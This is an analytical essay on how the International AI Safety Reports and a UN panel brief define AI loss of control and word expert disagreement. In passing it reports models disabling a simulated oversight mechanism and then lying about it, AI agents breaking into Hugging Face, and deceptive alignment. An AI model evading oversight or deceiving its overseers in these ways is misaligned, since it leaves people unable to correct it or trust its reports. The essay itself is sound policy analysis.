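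The third view depends on multiplying a probability by the size of the harm. To use invented numbers, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a large effort at prevention. A sceptic can answer that nobody knows whether the right figure is 1% or one in a billion, and that multiplying any guess by an enormous number produces an alarming result. The report does not settle this disagreement, which it attributes partly to the difficulty of interpreting the evidence and extrapolating from it.

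The time period also varies within the 2025 report. In the executive summary, the three views concern "the next several years", but the box of key information at the start of the full section gives the same views without a time limit. Someone who thinks loss of control is implausible by 2030 but likely by 2060 would therefore belong to a different group depending on which page they read. The writers are clearer about when AI might become capable of escaping control. They could not rule out such systems within several years if AI advanced extremely rapidly, but otherwise thought them unlikely in that time.

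The 2025 executive summary reports a "broad consensus" that general-purpose AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. The full section limits this consensus to *active* loss of control, so the summary claims slightly more than the section supports. Passive loss of control requires people to trust an AI system too much, as many did in 2024, but the system doesn't need to be able to deceive or hack anyone.

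### Does it fit the definition of a malfunction?

The report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, which its glossary defines as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. A misaligned agent that resists shutdown easily fits this definition, since neither its developer nor its user intended it to resist.

The term "malfunction" fits less well if a user tells the system to escape. The system then does what its user intends, though probably not what its developer intends, and the glossary leaves open whether failing one of them is enough to count as a malfunction. If the developer is the one who wants AI to take over, nothing has malfunctioned. This case isn't clearly malicious use either, because someone who sincerely believes that AI should succeed us may not consider it harm.

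A gradual handover fits the malfunction category worst. For example, a tax office might let an AI system choose which returns to audit. Inspectors check every choice at first, and later one in ten. After some years, the inspectors who knew how to choose have retired, and nobody can tell whether the system chooses well. The office intended every step and the system worked as its supplier had promised, so by the glossary's definition there was no malfunction. The case looks much more like a systemic risk. It is also unclear when the office lost control. The report defines control as an ability, so inspectors who stop checking still have it. They lose it later, perhaps when the last person who could do the job leaves.

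Bengio and colleagues removed most of this problem in 2026 by limiting their section to active cases, because the section on human autonomy is in the systemic group. Another solution would be a separate category, as in the British discussion paper. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford submission on the design of a UN panel, recommends defining risk to include malicious use and loss of control, "as well as risks related to malfunction".

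There is some reason to keep loss of control beside bias, though. According to the 2025 glossary, misalignment can mean a conflict with the values of "specific communities, or society as a whole". A chatbot that marks down Black women's job applications is misaligned in that sense, so the two risks can have the same cause. Unfortunately, the section on loss of control later narrows the term to conflicts with the intentions of "both its developers and its users". Under that definition, the chatbot would count as aligned if the employer using it were content with its choices.

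### The 2026 report and the UN panel's brief

Bengio and colleagues changed the end of the definition in the second edition, so that regaining control now has to be "either extremely costly or impossible". Their executive summary keeps the old phrase about "no clear path". The new wording covers a case the old one arguably missed, in which people know how to stop a system but would have to shut down half the world's data centres to do it.

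The second edition reduces the three expert views to two. Some experts find loss of control implausible, and others find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention given its potential severity. The view that it is simply likely is no longer listed separately. The new table of capabilities omits "scheming", which the 2025 writers had defended as a description of behaviour that implied no human-like thought. The nearest entry is "oversight evasion". The second edition also adds the deployment environment, including the access and permissions people give a system, as a third factor alongside capabilities and the tendency to use them.

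The International AI Safety Report 2026 still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control. Much of its evidence to the contrary came from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

Seven months later, on 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief. The UN General Assembly had created the 40-member panel in August 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. A break-in at Hugging Face that summer by AI agents OpenAI was testing prompted the brief. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), humans have lost control in the brief's sense when they "cannot reliably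 direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own.

| Text | Who lacks control | How lasting the loss must be |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Society | Not stated |
| 2025 report | Everyone | No clear path to regaining control |
| 2026 report | Everyone | Regaining control extremely costly or impossible |
| UN brief | Humans | Not stated |

The UN definition is close to the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which Bengio had also helped to write, and is much easier to meet than the definition in either full edition of the Safety Report. If an AI system obeyed an order to stop 99 times out of 100, humans could not *reliably* stop it, even if their next attempt worked. The Hugging Face break-in was not a loss of control by the 2025 definition, since people halted it, but one could argue that it was by the UN definition, at least for a while. The panel more cautiously presents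 the incident as a warning about one route to losing control. It has to speak of "severe" loss of control when it means the kind of disaster that the Safety Report's definition was written for.

The brief gives no probability or date for severe loss of control, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The press release is nonetheless more urgent in tone than any edition of the Safety Report. Bengio named three conditions for losing control: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it. These are nearly the same as the three factors in the 2026 report. This time, he said, "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The press release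 warns that stopping one incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today, and it does not repeat the earlier consensus that current systems lack the capabilities to escape control.

### Speculation or product fault?

Researchers who focus on present harms can object that the heading "malfunctions" presents loss of control, a speculative risk, as if it were a documented harm. Unreliable and biased AI systems had already hurt people by January 2025, but loss of control had not. A hurried reader who sees the three listed together could think that AI systems had already escaped human control.

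Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a related complaint about the UN brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that a company's legal liability is reason enough to act without appealing to a contested catastrophe. They say the system "did exactly what it was built to do". If so, it did not malfunction in the Safety Report's sense either. They also object that the brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, even though it explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. An earlier Tech Policy Press article about the same panel, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, calls warnings of existential risk "free advertising" for the industry.

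The best defence of the 2025 report against the charge of speculation is that it calls loss of control hypothetical in the first line of the section and lists it as an emerging risk, not an established one. Sorting risks by cause implies nothing about how good the evidence is. A 2018 risk assessment that covered only harms with known victims would have missed covid. The events of 2026 also made the charge harder to sustain, at least for the early stages of the scenario.

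The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. The phrase "loss of control" doesn't identify who is responsible, and neither full edition's section on it discusses who should pay for the damage. Bengio and his colleagues did write that competition can lead companies to accept larger risks, and the third factor in the 2026 edition is about human decisions. The UN panel conceded that the immediate lesson of the break-in was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the brief also discusses liability, but they think it gives far more attention to technical remedies.

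Catastrophic-risk researchers have the opposite objection, that "malfunction" makes a possible catastrophe sound like a product fault. ControlAI, the campaign group behind *Superintelligent AI*, says on its website that AI poses an "extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. Readers who agree will find it strange that the report puts a possible cause of human extinction in section 2.2.3, after unreliable and biased chatbots. Owners can usually return a faulty product or have it repaired, but loss of control by definition has no clear remedy. In deceptive alignment, the form that worries many of these researchers most, the system would even seem to work properly. The 2025 report compares this to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa only while its owner is at home.

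One can reply that the word "malfunction" doesn't limit the size of the harm, since the reactor at Chernobyl malfunctioned too. The word also presents the problem as one for people who know how to test machines and build in safeguards, which may be more useful to a government than apocalyptic language. And the 2025 section mentions extinction in its first bullet point, so anyone who reads it will know how serious the harm could be. But the executive summary uses the word "malfunctions" and not "extinction", so the objection still holds for ministers who read only the summary.

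## How does the report word disagreement among experts?

The International AI Safety Report rarely states how many experts hold a view. For example, it gives no count for any of the views on loss of control. A minister who reads only the summary therefore has to rely on words such as "some" and "many".

Reports were supposed to give a fuller account of disagreement. Under principle 8 of the UK government's procedures, they should "clearly state where expert consensus exists", acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees, and present the debate objectively. Paragraphs 31 to 33 cover disputes within the Expert Advisory Panel. The Chair makes the final decision, but members who still disagree after seeing a near-final draft can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

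Only Panel members have the right to state their dissent in the report. Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, so readers could learn of a dispute between them only through the writers' phrasing. The International AI Safety Report 2025 says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but not which questions or who holds which view. Readers therefore can't tell whether "some experts" means people listed at the front of the report or people who had no part in it.

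Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that "dissecting these differences" would lead to better-informed policy. Dissecting them is a higher standard than recording that experts disagree.

### What "many" and "some" tell a reader

The table gives one example of each of the main types of phrase in the 2025 report.

| Type of phrase | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Broad consensus" | It would help to know how fast AI will advance and how models work internally | Wide agreement |
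| "Many economists expect" | New jobs could offset job losses, partly or even completely | Agreement within one profession, of unknown extent |
| "Some experts think" | The emerging risks are decades away (others think a few years) | That somebody holds the view |
| "Evidence is limited" | How common and how effective AI-assisted manipulation of public opinion is | The amount of research |

The consensus described in the summaries is mostly about the present or about what to study. Experts agreed that the AI of the time could not escape control, that understanding how models reach their outputs should be a priority, and that people should judge the risk of an open-weight model against the alternatives already available. The "broad consensus" on a list of research questions is agreement about which questions are still unanswered.

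"Many economists expect" sounds like a majority, though 30% of economists would also be many. These economists also expect only that new jobs *could* make up for the losses, and somebody who gave that outcome a one-in-ten chance could accept the wording. "Some" is an even weaker claim, and it does not always come with an opposing view. For instance, "some experts" expect the global divide in AI research to contribute to inequality, and the summary does not mention any who doubt it.

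Phrases about limited evidence describe how much evidence exists, not whether experts disagree, although readers can easily confuse the two. Evidence can be scarce because a harm is rare, because few people have looked for it, or because governments keep the research secret, as Bengio and his colleagues note of biological and chemical weapons. Readers can also easily misread "limited evidence of harm" as "evidence of limited harm", which is a serious mistake.

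### "Anything from slow to extremely rapid"

The broadest claim in the 2025 key findings is that further advances in capabilities "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid" in the coming months and years. The supporting chapter is more specific.

The writers start with the computing power used to train leading AI models, which had been growing about fourfold a year. That rate roughly matches their projections that it would reach 100 times its 2023 level by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. They thought growth on this scale was likely to be feasible, though not guaranteed. Experts mainly disagreed about how much the extra computing power would improve the models' capabilities.

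Some researchers argued that AI systems relied at least partly on memorised patterns and lacked common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. They thought more computing power would not fix this and that the new ideas needed might take years. Others pointed to "scaling laws", the regular improvement in models as developers gave them more data and computing power, and to earlier limitations that had disappeared as models grew. Both sides had evidence. On one test of mathematical problem-solving, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later. But when researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to simple word problems, the accuracy of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 fell by 17.5%.

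Taken literally, the claim rules out only a complete halt or a decline. It doesn't define "slow" or "extremely rapid", or indicate which is more probable. It is still useful to a government that has planned only for slow progress, because it shows that the plan is incomplete. The chapter says explicitly that policymakers will need to account for all these scenarios.

The interim report was more informative than the 2025 summary. It said some experts thought a slowdown was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The 2025 summary says experts "variously support the possibility" of slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances. A cautious person could support all three possibilities, so the later wording no longer shows that there were two sides.

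Bengio narrowed the range somewhat in his Chair's note about o3. He wrote that o3's results were evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought out of reach. A dagger beside the claim refers readers to this note, which shows which way Bengio was leaning, though he was speaking only for himself.

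### Why the experts disagree

Principle 8 is to state both that experts disagree and why. The interim report attributes the disagreement over future risks to experts' different expectations about what society will do to limit those risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast capabilities will advance.

Suppose two experts agree that there is a 20% chance that AI will soon be able to help amateurs shut down a power grid. One expects laws and safeguards to remove 95% of the danger, and so puts the risk of an attack at 1%. The other expects them to remove only half, and puts it at 10%. Anyone who reads that "experts disagree about the risk" will assume that they disagree about AI, when they actually disagree about what governments and companies will do. The lower estimate is also awkward for a minister to rely on, because it assumes that officials will act. If the minister does less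 because of it, the estimate will be too low.

The writers leave this explanation out of the 2025 key findings and say only that experts "interpret the existing evidence on these risks differently". They still attribute the dispute over the pace of progress to different views on scaling. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traced differences between experts' economic forecasts mainly to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Two economists who both expect very rapid progress may therefore still disagree about jobs.

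Experts may also disagree because some of them know little about AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity with the concepts could make people less worried, but it could also be that people who aren't worried don't read about the subject. The paper is hardly neutral, since it warns that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic".

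### The evidence dilemma

In the 2025 report, Bengio and his colleagues describe the "evidence dilemma" that unresolved disagreement poses for governments. Measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. Their example of a risk that emerged suddenly is students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

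The dilemma shifts the discussion from who is right to what to do while nobody knows. The two experts on the power grid still disagree about whether the risk of an attack is 1% or 10%. Suppose an attack would cost €10 billion, and a further €50 million precaution would certainly prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 0.5%, so both experts should support it. If it cost €500 million, the threshold would be 5%, and they would give opposite advice. Some scientific disputes therefore don't affect a decision, but a government can tell which ones only if somebody is willing to estimate the costs and probabilities.

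The writers don't make such estimates, but they describe two kinds of policy that may reduce the dilemma. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards. In the other, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The writers mention both briefly, as though they were similar, but the policies place the burden of proof on opposite sides. If the evidence is unclear, the first lets the release go ahead and the second stops it. The writers were not allowed to recommend either. The interim conclusion had appealed to the "precautionary principle", which leans towards acting early, but the 2025 conclusion doesn't mention it.

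### Ireland's objections

The interim report has a short section headed "Differing views". It contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, his country's nominee to the Panel.

Seoighe found the report's tone "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as not predetermined. But he thought its language could give the impression that the outlook for humanity was bleak "no matter what steps are taken", which might weaken its effect on policymakers.

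The other was about content. Seoighe wanted future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which examine, before anyone develops or deploys a system, how it might affect people's rights. He called their absence a "significant omission".

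The 2025 report has no section for dissenting views. A list of acronyms and a glossary follow the conclusion. The rules also allowed dissent in footnotes, but the footnotes in the key findings and executive summary only direct readers to the Chair's note. The Panel's members either were satisfied or did not think a dissenting note was worth the effort.

There is some evidence that the writers responded to Ireland's concerns. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), published the day after the report, Seoighe said that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with this in later versions. He added that Susan Leavy, an Irish AI ethicist, had joined the "core writing group", though the report lists her as a senior adviser. Seoighe now described the aim as making sure that the report referred to the effects on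 individuals and their rights, which is a more modest request than the one he made in 2024. The 2025 section on fake content, for example, does refer to "universal human rights", but this does not amount to an assessment.

No known document shows whether the writers also changed the tone because of Seoighe. But they added a line to the key findings that reads almost like a reply: "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future." They then acknowledge that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism". They also added a sentence to the front matter saying that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications".

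The line is only partly successful as a reply. The interim report had already said that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", but Seoighe complained anyway, because the language around that statement bothered him. The 2025 report still has many pages on safeguards that fail. The new line mentions the problem of fatalism, but a list of measures that worked would have been a stronger answer. It also attributes the decisions to "societies and governments", and Timnit Gebru and her co-authors would probably have wanted it to include companies.

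### The climate panel's "likely"

The IPCC gives its writers a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, while "unlikely" means at most 33%. The writers can also state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree.

Bengio and his colleagues use words for likelihood in their everyday sense. They write in the 2025 report that it is "likely feasible" for developers to keep rapidly increasing the resources they use for training, and that sudden large improvements in algorithms are rare but "cannot be ruled out". A reader could reasonably take the first phrase to mean 55% or 90%, and the second to mean 1% or 20%.

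One argument for avoiding the IPCC's scale was that climate scientists can check their models against long temperature records, whereas AI researchers have no record of machines escaping human control. Some contributors also objected in principle to estimating the probability of such events. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a book by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that estimating the probability of risk from AGI is "not meaningful" because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If the report had given a percentage for loss of control, it would have implied that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong.

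That objection does not apply to the IPCC's confidence scale, which needs no probabilities. On that scale, the evidence that AI systems are biased would be strong, with high agreement, and the evidence on the likelihood of loss of control would be limited, with low agreement. The AI Safety Report often contains the same information, but readers have to piece it together from wording that varies between sections.

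Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when a fixed scale defines them. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on members of the public. Many took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even with the official definitions available. Readers interpreted the terms more accurately when the number appeared next to the word.

### How many experts are "some"?

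Surveys can supply at least rough versions of the missing numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes figures from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of the 1,321 people who answered it said 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2%.

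For the median to be 5% and the mean 16.2%, the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least about 27%. The median respondent gave a one-in-twenty chance of something terrible, and a large minority gave much more, so the answers don't suggest one camp that sees no danger and another that expects disaster. The report's wording, "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely", leaves out the middle of this range, although its further category of a "modest-likelihood risk" partly describes it.

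The survey question was about extinction or disempowerment through AI in general, which isn't the same as loss of control. The results also depend on who answers. Before the public Harvard event named in the 2026 paper's title, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in wording and the progress of AI since 2023. A report that included such numbers would still have to identify the respondents.

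"Experts disagree" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that each expert is confident of a different answer or that all of them are unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. If experts hold firm but opposed views, government officials can ask both sides for their reasons, but if everybody is unsure, more consultation will achieve little.

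Numbers also make it possible to see when experts were wrong. In 2025, the panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the panel gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). A forecast of 60% by 2040 allows for an early success, but few people reading it would have expected one within a year. A claim that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" can never be shown wrong in this way, which makes it safe for its writers but not much help to readers.

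Precise figures can mislead too. Reports of the same panel gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, pointed out that panellists had forecast which of three scenarios would *best match* events, not whether any scenario would come true in full. The commenter added that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had agreed to correct this. Repeated surveys can at least show how opinion changes. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists revisited a question they had first answered in summer 2025.

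### False balance and the demand for evidence

The phrase "some experts think" gives equal standing to a view held by three people and a view held by three thousand. Critics could easily accuse Bengio's report of false balance for this reason, though no well-known critic seems to have done so. Broadcasters created the same problem when they invited one climate scientist and one sceptic to a debate, which made a lopsided question look evenly divided. A researcher who studies present harms could say the phrase makes speculation about machines taking over look respectable, and one who studies catastrophic risks could say it makes complacency look respectable.

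The 2023 survey is a fairly good reply to the complaint of false balance, because balance is false only when nearly all experts agree, and AI researchers' views varied widely. The 2025 report also lists established and emerging harms separately, so it does not present every claim as equally well supported. The remaining complaint is that the wording would have been the same if the experts had split 95 to 5.

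Casper and colleagues raise a different problem: governments can demand too much evidence. Stephen Casper has helped write all three editions of the report, and the paper isn't an attack on it. It objects to politicians, investors and academics who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI, including the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Several of those seventeen, among them Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, also advised Bengio, so people on both sides of this argument helped to produce the report.

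According to Casper and colleagues, the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. Researchers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but they have much more trouble detecting the subtler associations that remain after training has removed the insults. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded during launch in 1986.

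Both camps of 2023 can use this argument, and opponents of regulation have demanded more evidence from both. Members of Congress opposed a California bill on advanced AI because there was "little scientific evidence" that such models could cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, argued similarly against rules on discrimination, saying there had been no "massive evidence" of a problem.

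Casper and colleagues also compare such statements to those of the tobacco industry's defenders in the 1960s. The comparison is only partly fair, because by 1965 the industry's allies were denying evidence that was already strong that smoking caused cancer, whereas much of the evidence about loss of control did not yet exist.

Casper and colleagues' solution is more persuasive. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is about process. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce process rules straight away, since these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registers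 of advanced models, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, Britain had adopted only one of the 15 by February 2025, a government institute for AI.

When critics object that this would burden companies, Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that any such laws would pass because the evidence had persuaded elected governments, which is supposedly what everybody wants. The two sides may also be closer than they sound. In their article, the seventeen authors asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and a register of models commits a government to very little.

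The report never tells governments to wait for proof, and its discussion of the evidence dilemma warns them against doing so. But a minister who wants to delay could quote its many sentences about limited evidence and leave out the warning.

### Scenarios and percentages in 2026

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues changed how they expressed uncertainty about the pace of progress. They replaced "slow to extremely rapid" with four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, each with a comparison from the history of technology.

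| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator, able to do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
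| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The range is wider than in 2025 because it now includes a stall. It is also much more informative, since each scenario describes what AI would be able to do, so somebody in 2030 could judge which one had come closest. The writers considered all four scenarios plausible and found "little expert consensus" on which was most likely.

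The report also gives some probabilities. Participants in a pilot study estimated the chance that AI research would soon speed up so much that two years brought as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer from experts in AI forecasting was 20%. "Superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events, said 8%, or 18% if they assumed that AI had become better than human researchers at projects lasting a month. This is probably the study that METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, describes running with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out where experts disagreed most. The figures show how much the two groups differed and what sort of evidence would bring them closer together, as principle 8 had called for.

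The wording on jobs also changed, from "Many economists expect" that new jobs could offset the losses to "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". Some still expected new jobs to make up for the losses, while others argued that automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The writers reported no effect on overall employment so far, only signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. The new wording is fairer to the pessimists but still doesn't indicate what share of economists they are.

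The description of the evidence dilemma now sounds a little more cautious about regulation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that measures taken too early might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". In 2026, they wrote that such measures might be "ineffective or even harmful", and that governments might become stuck with them. The passages that introduce the dilemma also no longer include the warning that waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk. Bengio and colleagues don't explain these changes. They also added "developers" to the list of those whose decisions will shape the future of AI. The 2025 key findings had named only societies and governments.

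The opening pages no longer include the contributors' statement that they continue to disagree on questions "minor and major". According to the new introduction, they "differ on some points". The report still gives no percentage for loss of control, on which they probably differ most.

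## Who accepted the report's wording, and who objected?

The International AI Safety Report is worded so cautiously that readers have little to reject, and few have rejected it outright. But people can accept a report in at least four ways, most of which don't require approving of its wording. Contributors agree to be listed by name, under a disclaimer that commits none of them to any particular sentence. Ministers who write a foreword endorse the report as a whole. Researchers who cite it may need one figure and dislike the rest. Officials who start writing "general-purpose AI" have adopted the report's vocabulary, but may have read only the summary.

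PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the second edition, includes a supportive statement from India that calls for "fair access to compute and data". The closest topic in the 2025 report was the global divide in AI research, which no longer had its own section in the second edition. India therefore endorsed an edition that gave less space to one of India's priorities.

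The Australian government adopted the report's vocabulary but named only some of its risks. Its web page on the report describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, and gives scams, help with hacking, unreliable answers, privacy problems and wider social impacts as examples of risks. It leaves out both bias and loss of control, so both camps in the 2023 debate could feel overlooked.

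### A safety engineer's objections

The most detailed published criticism of the 2025 report's wording known so far is *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which appeared within a week of the report. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. He shares several concerns with researchers who focus on AI's present harms, including inequality, environmental damage and the political power of technology companies. He also cites the 2021 paper on large language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote.

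Dobbe objects mainly to the report's use of the word "safety". The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", with examples such as giving users dangerous information. Dobbe thinks this confuses safety with reliability. A reliable component does what it should, but safety depends on how the machines, people and rules around it work together.

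He gives two examples. A facial recognition system that reliably identifies everyone may still be dangerous, because a malicious owner can use it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast may be unreliable without endangering a flight, because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

The facial recognition example is only partly fair to the report, because the report's definition of safety also mentions systems "being used for nefarious purposes". Dobbe acknowledges that this phrase allows a broader understanding. His complaint about the glossary entry for "system" is stronger. The entry describes a system as AI models combined with parts such as user interfaces and content filters, and leaves out the people who use it. A reader who adopts this definition will think of better filters before staff training, working procedures or a ban.

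He also objects to presenting malfunctions as a cause of "unintended harm". The 2025 executive summary says serious risks can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Dobbe asks whose intentions matter. Once a developer knows a model invents facts, the resulting harm is foreseeable, and Dobbe thinks the developer should be responsible for preventing it. Otherwise the user may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure.

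The glossary is better than the summary on this point because it defines malfunction by what the developer *or* user intended, but many more people read summaries than glossaries. One could also reply that someone can be to blame for a harm they didn't intend, as when a car maker skimps on brakes. Dobbe would probably answer that the writers should then have said who was to blame.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Software has few of the limits that physical materials place on engineers, so companies keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the product should or shouldn't do. Nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing where people will use it, and a general-purpose model has no particular place of use. He would often prefer simpler, specialised models where lives are at stake.

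Dobbe is objecting to the technology here, and hardly to the term. He uses "general-purpose AI" himself, and it suits his argument better than "frontier AI" would because it names the feature he distrusts. He doesn't object to having such a report either. He calls its main conclusions "quite comprehensive and informative" and is pleased that it recognises the need for system safety, though he regrets that the executive summary leaves this out. He also wanted the writers to explain how they chose which risks to list.

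The larger organisations that study present harms have been quieter than Dobbe. Neither the Ada Lovelace Institute in London nor AI Now, an American institute critical of large technology companies, is known to have published a response to the 2025 report's wording. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed drafts of both full editions, so it may have objected privately. It may also have been satisfied, or have had more urgent work.

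The institute's earlier research offers only a hint of its view. In 2024, according to UKAuthority, the institute found that evaluations of advanced AI were useful but not enough on their own to determine whether a product was safe. The 2025 report is similarly doubtful about testing. But neither that agreement nor the institute's silence on the wording shows that it accepts "malfunction" as a name for discrimination.

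### What two contributors wrote three months later

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contributed to the 2025 report. In April 2025 they set out their own position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people should think of AI as a technology like others, and that this view leads to "fundamentally different conclusions" about reducing its risks than thinking of it as humanlike does.

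They approach catastrophic risks through resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI would be hard to control, and write that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy, which is close to the purpose of Bengio's report.

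None of this contradicts the 2025 report, because it recommends no policies and records that some experts find loss of control implausible. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore sign as contributors without compromising their views. They probably could not have done so if the report had recommended, for example, halting the development of more powerful models. Their own essay also departs from the report's three groups of risks by examining accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment.

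The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster and more dangerous progress, answered them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict "speed limits", that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that controlling AI is sufficient even if nobody manages to align it with human aims. Daniel Kokotajlo of the project had already debated both men, and his colleague Eli Lifland had debated Kapoor.

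A minister could learn more about why experts disagree from that exchange than from "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely", because the participants are named and answer each other's claims. But the minister would have to find the exchange, follow it and decide whom to trust, and governments had commissioned the report to do that work for them.

The reply addresses Narayanan and Kapoor, however, not the report. It shows that catastrophic-risk researchers reject the views of two contributors, but not whether they found the report too hedged.

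### Bengio speaks for himself

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, two days after the UN panel's brief on loss of control. The table compares *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* with the 2025 report.

| | 2025 report | Bengio's speech, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | General-purpose AI | Frontier AI |
| Risks | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Catastrophic misuse, power concentration, loss of control |
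| Timing | Experts differ on how "likely or imminent" the worst risks are | "The dangers are real and imminent" |
| Policy | No recommendations | Licences, compulsory liability insurance, proof of safety before training and deployment |

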